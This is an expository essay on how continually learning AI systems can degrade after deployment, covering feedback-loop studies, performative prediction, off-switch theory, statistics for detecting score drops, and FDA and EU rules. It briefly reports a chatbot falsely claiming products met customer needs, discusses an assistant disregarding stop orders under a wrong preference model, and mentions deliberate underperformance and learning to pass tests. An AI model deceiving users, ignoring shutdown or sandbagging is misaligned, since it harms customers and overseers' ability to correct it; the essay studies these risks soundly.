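Another approach is to show evaluators the consequences before asking for their opinion. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots with a language model playing the customer. They measured the real benefit of a purchase by scoring it −1 if it failed the customer's requirement and up to 1 if it was suitable and cheap. When the customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. One chatbot falsely claimed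 that two televisions had the resolution the customer wanted. When the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before giving a rating, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and a study with human participants also favoured this method. The method suits purchases, whose consequences are easy to simulate, but a simulation of whether code will be maintainable in a year would be much less reliable.

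### When a small model learns from its users

In November 2026, Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how such errors build up over many updates. A small language model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted, changing a small set of added weights. Kongsilp varied the judge and tested the model on 50 separate tasks, scored from 0 to 100. The whole study covered 127 runs of up to a year, including some with a larger model and a different set of tasks. In the first comparison, the model started at about 13, and after two weeks the average scores were:

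| What decided which attempts to learn from | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's explicit verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23 |
| No learning | 14 |

The model that judged itself had reached a score of 55 by day 7, so a developer who stopped watching after a week would have reported a success. The later fall was lasting. In five year-long runs where the model judged itself with the user's words, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

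Kongsilp also built a separate judge that read only the user's request and reaction. In tests with simulated users who were often polite about failures, one version of the judge counted thanks for trying as approval. Three of its five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after one night and never recovered. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. These runs were learning from only about two attempts a day, and the cause of the decline is unknown.

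The other set of tasks fits the theory of partly informed evaluators. The model worked in customer service, and the simulated customers could not see the database that showed whether it had done what they asked. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. It still fell to 13% when it learned only from true successes, so misleading thanks explain only part of the drop. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, which both versions practised. The model completed 2% of these when it learned from customers' thanks and 35% when it learned only from true successes.

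Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, runs with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model has only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since every run began at about the same level. Of 20 runs with the separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. The results may not carry over to larger models or real users. The skill was also simple, as the model mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of running out of steps.

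### When the experts disagree

Kongsilp could compare every judge with a known outcome, but in medicine the standard is often other experts' opinions. Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, measured how much the choice of experts matters. Electrographic status epilepticus is a dangerous state of prolonged or repeated seizures that doctors diagnose from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Five specialists independently read 604 EEGs from three hospital systems, and two more read 382 of them. None had any other information about the patients.

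A majority of the specialists found the condition in 8 recordings. Individual specialists detected between 1 and all 8 of these, and the one who detected all 8 also reported the condition in about 14% of the other recordings. The usual standard in this field is agreement between two of three experts. Under that standard, the number of positive cases ranged from 4 to 18, depending on which three specialists were used.

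The AI system's measured accuracy therefore depended on the panel. Against the full majority, it detected 7 of the 8 cases and raised about 36 false alarms. Against panels of three, it detected a median of 71% of cases, compared with 50% for the specialists outside the panel, but it raised more false alarms than they did. With so few cases, one changed diagnosis moves the detection rate by many percentage points. More recordings would make these figures more precise, but determining which specialists were right would require data on what happened to the patients, which the researchers did not have. The researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the system.

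Disagreement among experts also limits how high anyone can score. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) that if a share p of experts choose the majority's answer, another expert's expected accuracy is also p. They compared three radiologists with a panel of five on 500 chest X-rays. The three were right about 95% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 63% when it split three to two.

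A system's score can therefore fall because its cases have become more contested. If the share of cases that split the panel three to two rises from 10% to 40% and the rest are unanimous, the accuracy of a reader whose skill hasn't changed drops from about 92% to 82%. Contested cases can also make a weak system look as good as an expert, because neither can reliably match a divided panel. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each level of agreement, which requires several opinions on every case.

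### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. If a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and therefore charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely. Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that arises when people act on its predictions. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

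θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower error when each is scored on the data it would produce. The stable and optimal models can differ. In one example, a coin's bias depends partly on the prediction, and retraining gives θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, retraining moves from 0 to 0.2, then 0.25, and settles near 0.27, but the error is lowest at 0.4.

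Retraining may not converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives ε < γ/β as a condition under which it does. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the error rises away from its minimum, and β how quickly the error's slope can change. The condition means that a small change in the model does not change people's behaviour too much.

Medical warnings can easily break this condition. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the blood pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 60% risk, and treatment prevents 40 of the 60 expected events. The records then show 20 events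 and 80 apparent false alarms, so a model retrained on them learns a 20% risk for such patients. If it warns only above 50%, the warnings stop, 60 of the next 100 patients have the event, and another round of retraining restores the warnings. The model keeps alternating between warning and not warning, and in each round without warnings, 40 more patients have the event than in a round with them.

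A stable model can be worse than an unstable one. Balcarcel and colleagues also imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients, just below the 10% that a hospital requires before it offers them ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood. The patients die without the machine, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. Further retraining doesn't change this prediction because it now matches the outcomes, even if better machines could have saved some of the patients.

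Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a simulation by Vaid and colleagues based on 130,000 critical-care admissions. Retraining could improve a model at first and then make it worse, because the new records included patients whose treatment the model had influenced. This decline may not show up in the usual measures. A study reviewed in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) found that repeated updates may increase false alarms while a common overall measure of accuracy stays steady. Retraining on the full history was more reliable than using only recent data.

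Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. The share of warnings that would have proved right without the tool is

P(event | warning) − C / P(warning),

where C is the change that the tool caused in the overall rate of events. Suppose the 100 patients with warnings were among 1,000 in the hospital. The tool prevented 40 events, so C is −0.04, and the corrected share is 0.2 + 0.04/0.1 = 60%, the original risk. In their simulations, the uncorrected share was too low by about 65% of its true value when the tool had raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, while the correction came close to the truth.

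The formula requires a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works, but nobody can verify from the records that the estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. Withholding warnings from randomly chosen patients would give a more direct estimate, but this is a form of exploration that would put those patients at risk.

### Staying uncertain about the goal

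If feedback cannot settle the goal, a system could remain uncertain about it and let a person decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed this idea in *The Off-Switch Game*. A machine is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to a person. It can act, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the person stop it. If the person knows U and stops the action whenever U is negative, deferring to the person is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E denotes the machine's expectation. Deciding alone is worth max(E[U], 0), which is never more than the value of deferring and usually less.

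Suppose a coding assistant estimates that reorganising a database has an 80% chance of a value of 10 and a 20% chance of a value of −30. Acting without asking is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. Asking first is worth 8, because the programmer would stop the change if it were harmful. An assistant that was certain of the value would gain nothing by asking. Asking is also less useful if the programmer makes mistakes. If the programmer answers wrongly with probability e, whether the change is good or harmful, asking is worth 8 − 14e, so the assistant should act alone once e exceeds about 43%.

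Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this argument depends on the machine having a correct model of human preferences. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the proposal, in which a machine learns what a person wants by observing them.) If the developer forgot to include lost data among the possible harms, the assistant gives no weight to the possibility that the change is harmful. It therefore learns nothing about the value of the change from an order to stop. It treats the order as the programmer's mistake and has no incentive to obey.

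The 40 wrong but approved answers show how ordinary training could produce the same failure. An assistant might start by giving equal weight to "reward what is correct" and "reward what is approved", and ask for help where they conflict. If it assumed that errors are random, after 1,000 ratings it would favour approval by 10⁵¹ to 1. It would then have almost no uncertainty left, and so little reason to defer. More feedback of the same kind would make this worse, so the proposal depends on the system having an accurate model of how people make mistakes.

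Carey argued that a system's obedience to an order to stop should depend on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the program works correctly. The assistant would then stop even if its model of the programmer's preferences were wrong. But someone would still have to know when to give the order, and the users who approved the 40 wrong answers saw no reason to object.

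## What an overseer can conclude from a falling score

The overseer of a learning system decides whether the system may continue, change or return to an earlier version. The overseer may be the developer, a regulator, an outside evaluator or an automatic monitor. If a coding assistant's share of correct edits falls from 90% to 88% after an update, the drop could have several causes, and the right response differs for each.

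### Observations that separate the causes

The fall may be a cost of learning that will disappear as learning goes on, or it may be lasting damage from the update. The environment may have changed, for example because programmers now send harder requests. Or the measure may be faulty and the edits as good as before. For each pair of explanations, some further observation would come out differently:

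| Explanations | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|
| Cost of learning or lasting damage | Train a shadow copy further, with exploration off, and see whether the old skill returns. |
| Cost of learning or changed environment | Give this week's requests to the old version. Its score drops too if the requests have become harder. |
| Cost of learning or faulty measure | Have experts grade a random sample of both versions' edits without knowing which version wrote them. |
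| Lasting damage or changed environment | Give last month's requests to both versions. If the update did damage, the new version does worse. |
| Lasting damage or faulty measure | Use a check that does not depend on the measure, such as running the code. |
| Changed environment or faulty measure | Score last month's stored edits again. If the same edits now score lower, the scoring has changed. |

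Most of these checks are possible only if the developer has kept the old version, its requests and its answers. If an outcome occurs only in live use, the overseer can alternate between the two versions in the live service so that both run under similar conditions. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning after deployment, cites the ride-hailing company Lyft, which uses such "switchback" experiments.

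Several causes can lower a score at once, and their effects may not add up. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a drop among its causes using Shapley values, which average each cause's effect over every possible order of the causes. Suppose harder requests alone would lower the score by 4 points, a data fault alone by 2, and both together by 9. The requests account for 4 points if they come first and 7 if they come second, so their share is the average, 5.5, and the fault's share is the remaining 3.5.

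An apparent change in the environment can also be a fault in the data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because the software fails to match some users with their listening records. Retraining may help in the first case, but in the second the software needs to be repaired.

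Since the service learns only later who has left, it has to estimate its current accuracy. One method gives more weight to past users who resemble current ones, which assumes that the users have changed. Another alters past users' records to match current ones but keeps their known outcomes, which assumes a data fault. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1:

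| Actual cause | Assume no change | Assume changed users | Assume a data fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed matching | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Assuming the wrong cause was worse than assuming nothing had happened. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend directly recording whether each data-processing step worked, because the shifted data alone cannot identify the cause.

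### How many cases a verdict takes

A fall can also be due to chance. Select Statistical Services' *Comparing Two Proportions* gives a standard formula for the number of cases needed from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 90% to 88%, n is about 3,830 graded edits per version, compared with about 200 for a fall from 90% to 80%.

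Random errors in the grading increase this number. If θ is the true success rate, q₁ the share of correct edits that graders mark correct, and q₀ the share of wrong edits that they mark wrong, the recorded rate is on average

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this relation to language models that grade other models' answers. If one label in ten is randomly wrong, q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, so a true score of 90% appears as 82% and a true score of 88% appears as 80.4%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, and the overseer needs about 9,350 cases per version to detect it.

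An overseer who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for θ, the true rate. Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates from a smaller set of answers that people have also graded. In one of their examples, about 200 such answers leave an uncertainty range of 10 percentage points, which is far too wide to establish a 2-point fall.

Grading more cases does not help when grading errors favour one version. Suppose 90% of the old version's edits are correct and 88% of the new version's are. Graders accept every correct edit, but they also accept 10% of the old version's wrong edits and 30% of the new version's, because the new ones look more professional. The old version's recorded score is 90% + 1% = 91%, and the new version's is 88% + 3.6% = 91.6%. After a million cases, the overseer would be almost certain, wrongly, that the new version was better.

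*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. The paper measures a grader's quality as J = q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions, one AI grader had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. When Fiedler used the same correction for both models, the comparison confidently favoured the worse one. The overseer should therefore have people check a sample of each version's answers separately, especially after an update that changes how persuasive the answers are.

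### Drops that end before detection

Suppose 500 of the coding assistant's edits are graded each day and the fall to 88% lasts two days. With those 1,000 edits, the overseer has only about a 30% chance of detecting the fall, or about 15% if one label in ten is wrong. Collecting 3,830 edits takes almost eight days. By then the assistant has recovered, and the average fall over the whole period is about half a point.

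A busier service collects cases faster, but may still have to wait for the outcomes. Cursor's Tab model receives 3,830 requests in less than a second, so the company can quickly detect a small change in how often users accept suggestions. If the outcome is whether the code still works a month later, having more requests does not shorten the wait. With a new version every two hours, the company would have deployed hundreds more by then.

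An automatic monitor can check after every case, but it needs a high threshold to avoid constant false alarms. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, study monitors that must raise the alarm within a fixed window after a change, with any later alarm counting as a miss. The evidence needed builds up over roughly

ln(ε) / D

cases, where ε is the average number of cases between false alarms and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between results after the change and before it. For a fall from 90% to 88%, D is about 0.0021. With one false alarm per 100,000 cases, the formula gives about 5,500 cases. Accepting a hundred times as many false alarms reduces this only to about 3,300. For a collapse to 60%, the figure is about 37 cases. Even this calculation is favourable to the monitor, because the theory assumes that it knows both success rates in advance and that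 the cases are independent.

A monitor can therefore stop a collapse quickly but will usually miss a brief, shallow drop. The drop in the example causes about 20 extra failures, which may be acceptable if programmers can easily correct them. But a service that updates every week could have the same drop 50 times a year. The overseer can look for a recurring drop by combining cases from the first two days after each of ten updates. The resulting 10,000 cases are enough to detect the pattern if the comparison set is equally large, but not to identify which updates caused it.

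### Learning, potential and retention

When developers update the test cases along with the system, a change in the score mixes the two effects. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, separate them for medical AI that changes in distinct steps. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Let M₀ and M₁ be the old and new versions, D₀ and D₁ the old and new test sets, and S(M | D) the score of version M on set D. Then

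learning = S(M₁ | D₁) − S(M₀ | D₁)

potential = S(M₀ | D₀) − S(M₀ | D₁).

Learning is the improvement that the update brings on current cases. Potential is how much the score would have fallen without an update. The observed change equals learning minus potential, so the same fall from 90% to 88% can have opposite explanations, as these invented figures illustrate:

| | Harder cases, useful update | Similar cases, harmful update |
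|---|---|---|
| Old version on old cases | 90% | 90% |
| Old version on new cases | 84% | 91% |
| New version on new cases | 88% | 88% |
| Potential | 6 points | −1 point |
| Learning | 4 points | −3 points |

Restoring the old version would cost 4 points in the first case and gain 3 in the second.

Retention is a weighted average of the new version's scores on all earlier test sets. Burgon and colleagues give each set about 61% of the weight of the next newer set, because old cases may no longer represent current patients. A developer can choose a different rate. If the hospital still treats patients like those in the oldest set, reducing that set's weight could hide a loss in performance on those patients.

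The researchers tested these measurements on a model that classified X-rays, with four updates and 25 repetitions of each experiment. They defined patient populations by the source of the images and the type of X-ray equipment. When one population gradually replaced another, learning closely followed potential, and both the score and retention stayed fairly stable. When they then froze all but the model's final layer during updates, the score gradually declined and learning never reached potential, but retention stayed fairly stable. The model had not forgotten the old cases but could not adapt enough to the new ones.

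In the third experiment, the data moved through three populations. The score peaked at the second update, when potential was lowest, so the peak was more likely due to easier cases than to a better model. At the third update, a new population arrived and the score fell slightly, although learning and retention both rose. An overseer who saw only the score would have rejected this useful update.

These were simulated changes with known diagnoses. The measurements depend on reliable labels for the new cases, and they compare finished versions, so they would miss a stability gap during training. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that repeatedly testing on the same small dataset can substantially inflate scores, because developers gradually fit the system to it. A method that restricts access to the test data reduces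 the inflation but makes the results less precise.

### How the comparison changes the verdict

Even with fixed test cases, an overseer's conclusion depends on which version serves as the baseline and when the overseer checks the score. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly updated two driving planners, programs that choose a car's path, on seven groups of scenes from real driving logs. For one planner, the predicted paths ended closer to the recorded human driving than the deployed version's in 6 of 12 runs. But in simulations where the planner controlled the car, it ended with a lower driving score than the deployed version in all 12.

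A common way to measure forgetting is to compare the final score on each group with the score just after the system learned that group. By that measure, the same planner lost only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be chance. Compared with the deployed version, it lost 0.135. Most of that loss was already present when the planner finished learning each group, so the common measure doesn't count it.

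The order of the updates affected whether damage appeared temporary. When the other planner adjusted only a small set of added weights, training on a group labelled "stationary" cut its driving score by 0.47. The planner finished at 0.318 when that group came last, compared with 0.823 for the deployed version. When the group came first, later updates repaired most of the damage and the planner finished at 0.776. The planner therefore needed further training, not just time, to recover.

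Li and colleagues recommend reporting the average and worst intermediate scores as well as the final one. They also count scenes that the deployed version passed and the updated version fails. Their main test had only 56 scenes, so it could reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 to 0.17 or larger. Two updated versions showed no detectable loss on it but scored slightly below the deployed version on a larger test with 630 scenes. An overseer should not treat "no significant difference" in a small test as evidence of recovery.

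### Evaluating a course of development

All these comparisons require versions that already exist. A system that learns separately from each user may have too many versions to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators study the ways it could develop, or its trajectories. Evaluators would run many copies through long series of interactions in an isolated environment. They would write some of the inputs, simulated users would supply others, and some copies would choose their own next tasks. Evaluators would periodically pause learning and test each copy. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) already scores systems over sequences of tasks in which the environment changes by design.

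A developer could then use the records to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change, and to decide how much temporary loss to expect. If 95 of 100 test copies recover from a certain kind of update within three days, a deployed copy that is still worse after ten days deserves attention.

Monitors need updating as the system learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a monitor tuned to the released version may raise alarms about inputs the system has since learned to handle, or miss new kinds of failure. A rise in alarms may therefore mean the monitor is out of date.

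Forecasts may fail even with a good monitor. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. A difference of one part in a million that doubles every session becomes as large as the original quantity after 20 sessions. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour. Every test copy could settle into a harmless pattern, while a rare series of inputs leads a deployed copy into a harmful one. Good runs therefore cannot rule out the danger, however many there are, although a single bad run would prove that it exists.

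Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can establish how common these problems are. They suggest designing systems that are easier to forecast, with limits on how much experience a system accumulates and circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. These proposals have no experimental results yet, and developers would not be required to adopt them.

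The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a measurable limit on how far a deployed system may drift from the version that evaluators tested. Exceeding the limit would automatically trigger a new evaluation. Developers would also log what the system learned, and evaluators would state how long their results remain valid. The Initiative acknowledges that none of these measures is mature.

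Choosing a measure of distance from the tested version is difficult. If the measure is the share of answers that differ, an assistant that corrects 10% of its answers drifts as far as one that makes 10% of them worse. Crossing the limit is therefore a better reason to re-evaluate the system than to restore the old version automatically. Dangerous actions also need their own tests, since an average can hide them. The Initiative adds that the system could learn from frequent evaluation to pass tests without becoming safer.

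### What an allowance must state

A developer that wants permission for a temporary performance loss should state before the update how deep the loss may be, how long it may last, which groups it may affect, what counts as recovery, and when the developer must roll the system back. Otherwise, the developer can explain any fall in the score as part of learning and any delay in recovery as a need for more time.

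The permitted drop in score needs to be measured from a fixed baseline. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies how small permitted losses add up over a series of updates, as they could under the bank BMO's 5% tolerance. This is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials. In the paper's simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules. Rules that limited the risk of bad approvals across the whole series controlled it and still approved most useful updates. For the same reason, *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing the permitted margin partly on the original placebo-controlled trials.

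A limit on performance loss that is measured only against the original version can allow a large drop. If an assistant has improved from 80% to 90%, a 2-point limit would let it fall to 78%. Adding a second limit, measured against the best approved version, can prevent this. Irreversible errors, such as deleting a customer's data, need a separate and much stricter limit.

Limiting both how far a score may fall and for how long limits the total harm. If an assistant makes 1,000 edits a day and its success rate may fall from 90% to 85% for seven days, it can make at most 350 extra failures. The deadline for recovery should also specify what training the system will receive, since the driving planner recovered only after further updates. A capable system might also underperform on purpose, which would be harder to notice if the allowance were open-ended.

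The limit must apply to each group that could bear the loss, and the overseer must be able to check it. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 graded cases per version. For a group with 50 graded edits a day from each version, that would take nearly two weeks, so a seven-day limit would expire before the overseer could enforce it. The developer could grade more edits, update the group later or leave it on the old version. If the limit allowed a 10-point fall, the overseer could check it in about four days, but the group could suffer a larger loss.

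The test of recovery should require evidence that any remaining loss is small. If the developer only has to show no significant difference, it can pass by testing very few cases. If both versions are truly 90% correct, ruling out a remaining loss of more than 2 percentage points takes about 3,530 cases from each version, at the same statistical error rates as before. The allowance should fix the dates of these tests, because testing daily until one succeeds would give a damaged system many chances to pass by luck. It should also require fresh cases and a test of older skills that users still need.

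The rollback rule should name the version to restore, the person or program that decides, and the deadline. An inconclusive result at the deadline should count as a failure, or developers would benefit from collecting too little data. But if the environment has changed, the old version may perform worse than the new one. The overseer should therefore test the old version on current requests before restoring it. If it does worse, the overseer should pause further learning while the developer repairs the new version. The rule should also cover data that the faulty version produced. In medicine, regulators can approve a plan for future changes in advance, which gives such commitments legal force.

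### When recovery is disputed

If people disagree about what a correct edit is, they may also disagree about whether the assistant has recovered. In an example from Feng and colleagues, developers compare the results of a blood test for early cancer with doctors' diagnoses over the next 30 months. Doctors may define the disease differently, some patients may never get a diagnosis, and the test result may change what patients and doctors do. A 30-day allowance based on diagnostic accuracy would expire more than two years before all the outcomes were known.

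If the outcome is delayed but will eventually be known, the developer can limit how many people use the new version until then. The overseer can check that limit by counting users, without knowing whether their results were correct. The limit does not reduce how badly an undetected loss affects each user.

When people disagree about the standard, the allowance can require performance to recover under each of the main views. Suppose reviewers who prefer minimal edits approve 90% of the assistant's changes before an update and 84% afterwards. Reviewers who prefer tidier code approve 80% before and 88% afterwards. The average rises from 85% to 86%, but the assistant has got worse by the first group's standard. If the developer has to name the standards in advance, it at least cannot choose the more flattering one after seeing the results.

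The standard used for grading may also change during the period. The FDA lists the effects of changing the reference standard, and how much change is acceptable, among the gaps in current knowledge. Grading both versions of the system under both standards would show how much of the fall comes from the new standard, but someone would still have to choose which standard applies.

The objection is therefore right that an allowance cannot replace an outcome specification, but an allowance can still cover results that nearly everyone agrees on, such as whether the code runs and whether the customer's data survive. For outcomes with no agreed test, the developer cannot show that a loss was temporary, and should keep the update in a shadow copy or offer it only to people who know that nobody can yet say whether it is better.

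## Regulation and research ethics

Suppose a hospital monitor would detect more emergencies after a month of learning on the wards, but fewer during that month. Under American and European rules, its manufacturer almost certainly could not release it. Regulators let manufacturers plan improvements in advance, but each new version has to pass its tests before patients depend on it. The main exception is a clinical trial, in which some patients may receive a treatment that turns out to be worse. Trials require ethics review and usually the patients' consent. Bioethicists disagree about whether a medical system that keeps learning should require the same.

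### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change normally has to apply again. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes planned changes when it applies to sell the device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the current advice on such plans for AI devices.

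A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes, how often the manufacturer will make them, and whether every device will change in the same way. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

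The FDA accepts only changes meant to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer tests each new version on data its developers have not had access to, and compares it with both the original device and the latest version. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it. It may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. That exception could become a loophole, because a manufacturer that investigates only failed tests gets extra chances to pass by luck.

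The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can face seizure of the device or a court injunction. The plan fixes how the manufacturer decides what is correct, as well as how much performance loss is permitted. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results by a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The company would need to submit a new application.

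Plans can cover devices that update themselves. The FDA advises manufacturers to set boundaries on automatic updates and to discuss them with the agency before applying. FDA-authorised devices that learn continuously are hard to find. Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024), in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, reported that regulators had mostly approved "locked" systems, which do not change in use. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 overview does not mention an authorised device that learns continuously.

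*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A plan may cover only updates that engineers make by hand, so having one is not evidence that a device learns continuously.

RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA is considering evaluating generative AI devices with an approach inspired by how medical authorities evaluate and license clinicians. Trainee doctors treat real patients under supervision while they are still less skilled than their seniors, so the comparison raises the question of whether software could also have a period of learning under supervision.

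### One update to a patient monitor

One of the FDA's examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Its plan requires the false-alarm rate to fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the monitor detects, to stay within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the following ones are invented.

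Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points, and the manufacturer has stored recordings of 1,000 emergencies and 5,000 stable periods. It runs the original version and two successive updates on all of them:

| | Original | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies detected | 900 | 890 | 880 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 750 | 700 |
| Change in sensitivity from the original | – | −1 point | −2 points |
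| 95% confidence interval for that change | – | −2.4 to +0.4 | −3.4 to −0.6 |
| Result | – | Pass | Fail |

The intervals assume that each update's output differs from the original's in 50 of the emergencies. The first update passes because even the worst end of its interval is within 3 points of the original. The second fails, although it is only 1 point worse than the first. If updates were compared only with the latest version, the second might have passed, and then another small loss after that.

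The result also depends on the size of the test. With only 200 emergencies and the same detection rates, the first update's interval would run from about −4.1 to +2.1 points, and the update would fail.

The FDA's rules therefore allow a device to get slightly worse in one respect in exchange for improving in another. In this example, the hospital misses 10 more emergencies in every 1,000 but has 250 fewer false alarms. This trade-off is agreed in advance, and the plan never requires the device to regain the lost sensitivity. The 10 additional missed emergencies could all come from one small group of patients. The FDA's guidance prompts manufacturers to consider which high-risk groups need separate tests, but it sets no general limit on the loss for each group.

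If the FDA later clears the updated monitor through a new application, that version can replace the original device as the standard of comparison for later devices. Small losses could then accumulate across applications, even though the plan prevents them from accumulating from one update to the next.

Suppose a third update would detect 85% of emergencies in its first month on the wards and 93% afterwards. If there are 1,000 emergencies a month, it would miss 50 more than the original in the first month and 30 fewer in each later month. Over a year, it would detect 280 more than the original. The plan would still block its release, because the version available on the first day fails the test.

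The manufacturer can often avoid the loss by letting the new version learn as a shadow copy, which receives the patients' signals but sounds no alarms. This works less well if the monitor needs to learn how nurses respond to its own alarms. The manufacturer would then have to test it on patients, which may require a formal study.

At an FDA webinar in January 2025, a member of a research ethics board asked whether studies under an authorised plan need the permission that the agency requires for some device trials. An official replied that it would depend on the device, that most such studies would probably not pose a significant risk, and that ethics boards would still be involved. A change risky enough to need the permission would probably be too significant for a plan, so a plan is a poor way to get approval for a risky period of learning.

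### European rules on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has two provisions on continued learning, both for "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. They do not include ordinary coding assistants.

Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. The provider must eliminate or reduce that risk as far as possible and address any loops that remain. The sepsis warnings described earlier, which looked false when treatment succeeded, show why such a rule is useful. But the article does not limit how far performance may fall.

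Article 43(4) requires a system that undergoes a "substantial modification" to have a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. Unlike the FDA's guidance, this exemption does not explicitly require a change to maintain or improve performance. A provider might therefore try to have a temporary fall in performance exempted by documenting it at the first assessment.

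Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. A documented fall in accuracy might comply if the system stayed above an appropriate level, but would not if the system fell below it. The exemption for changes documented in advance doesn't lift these requirements, because it only removes the need for a new assessment.

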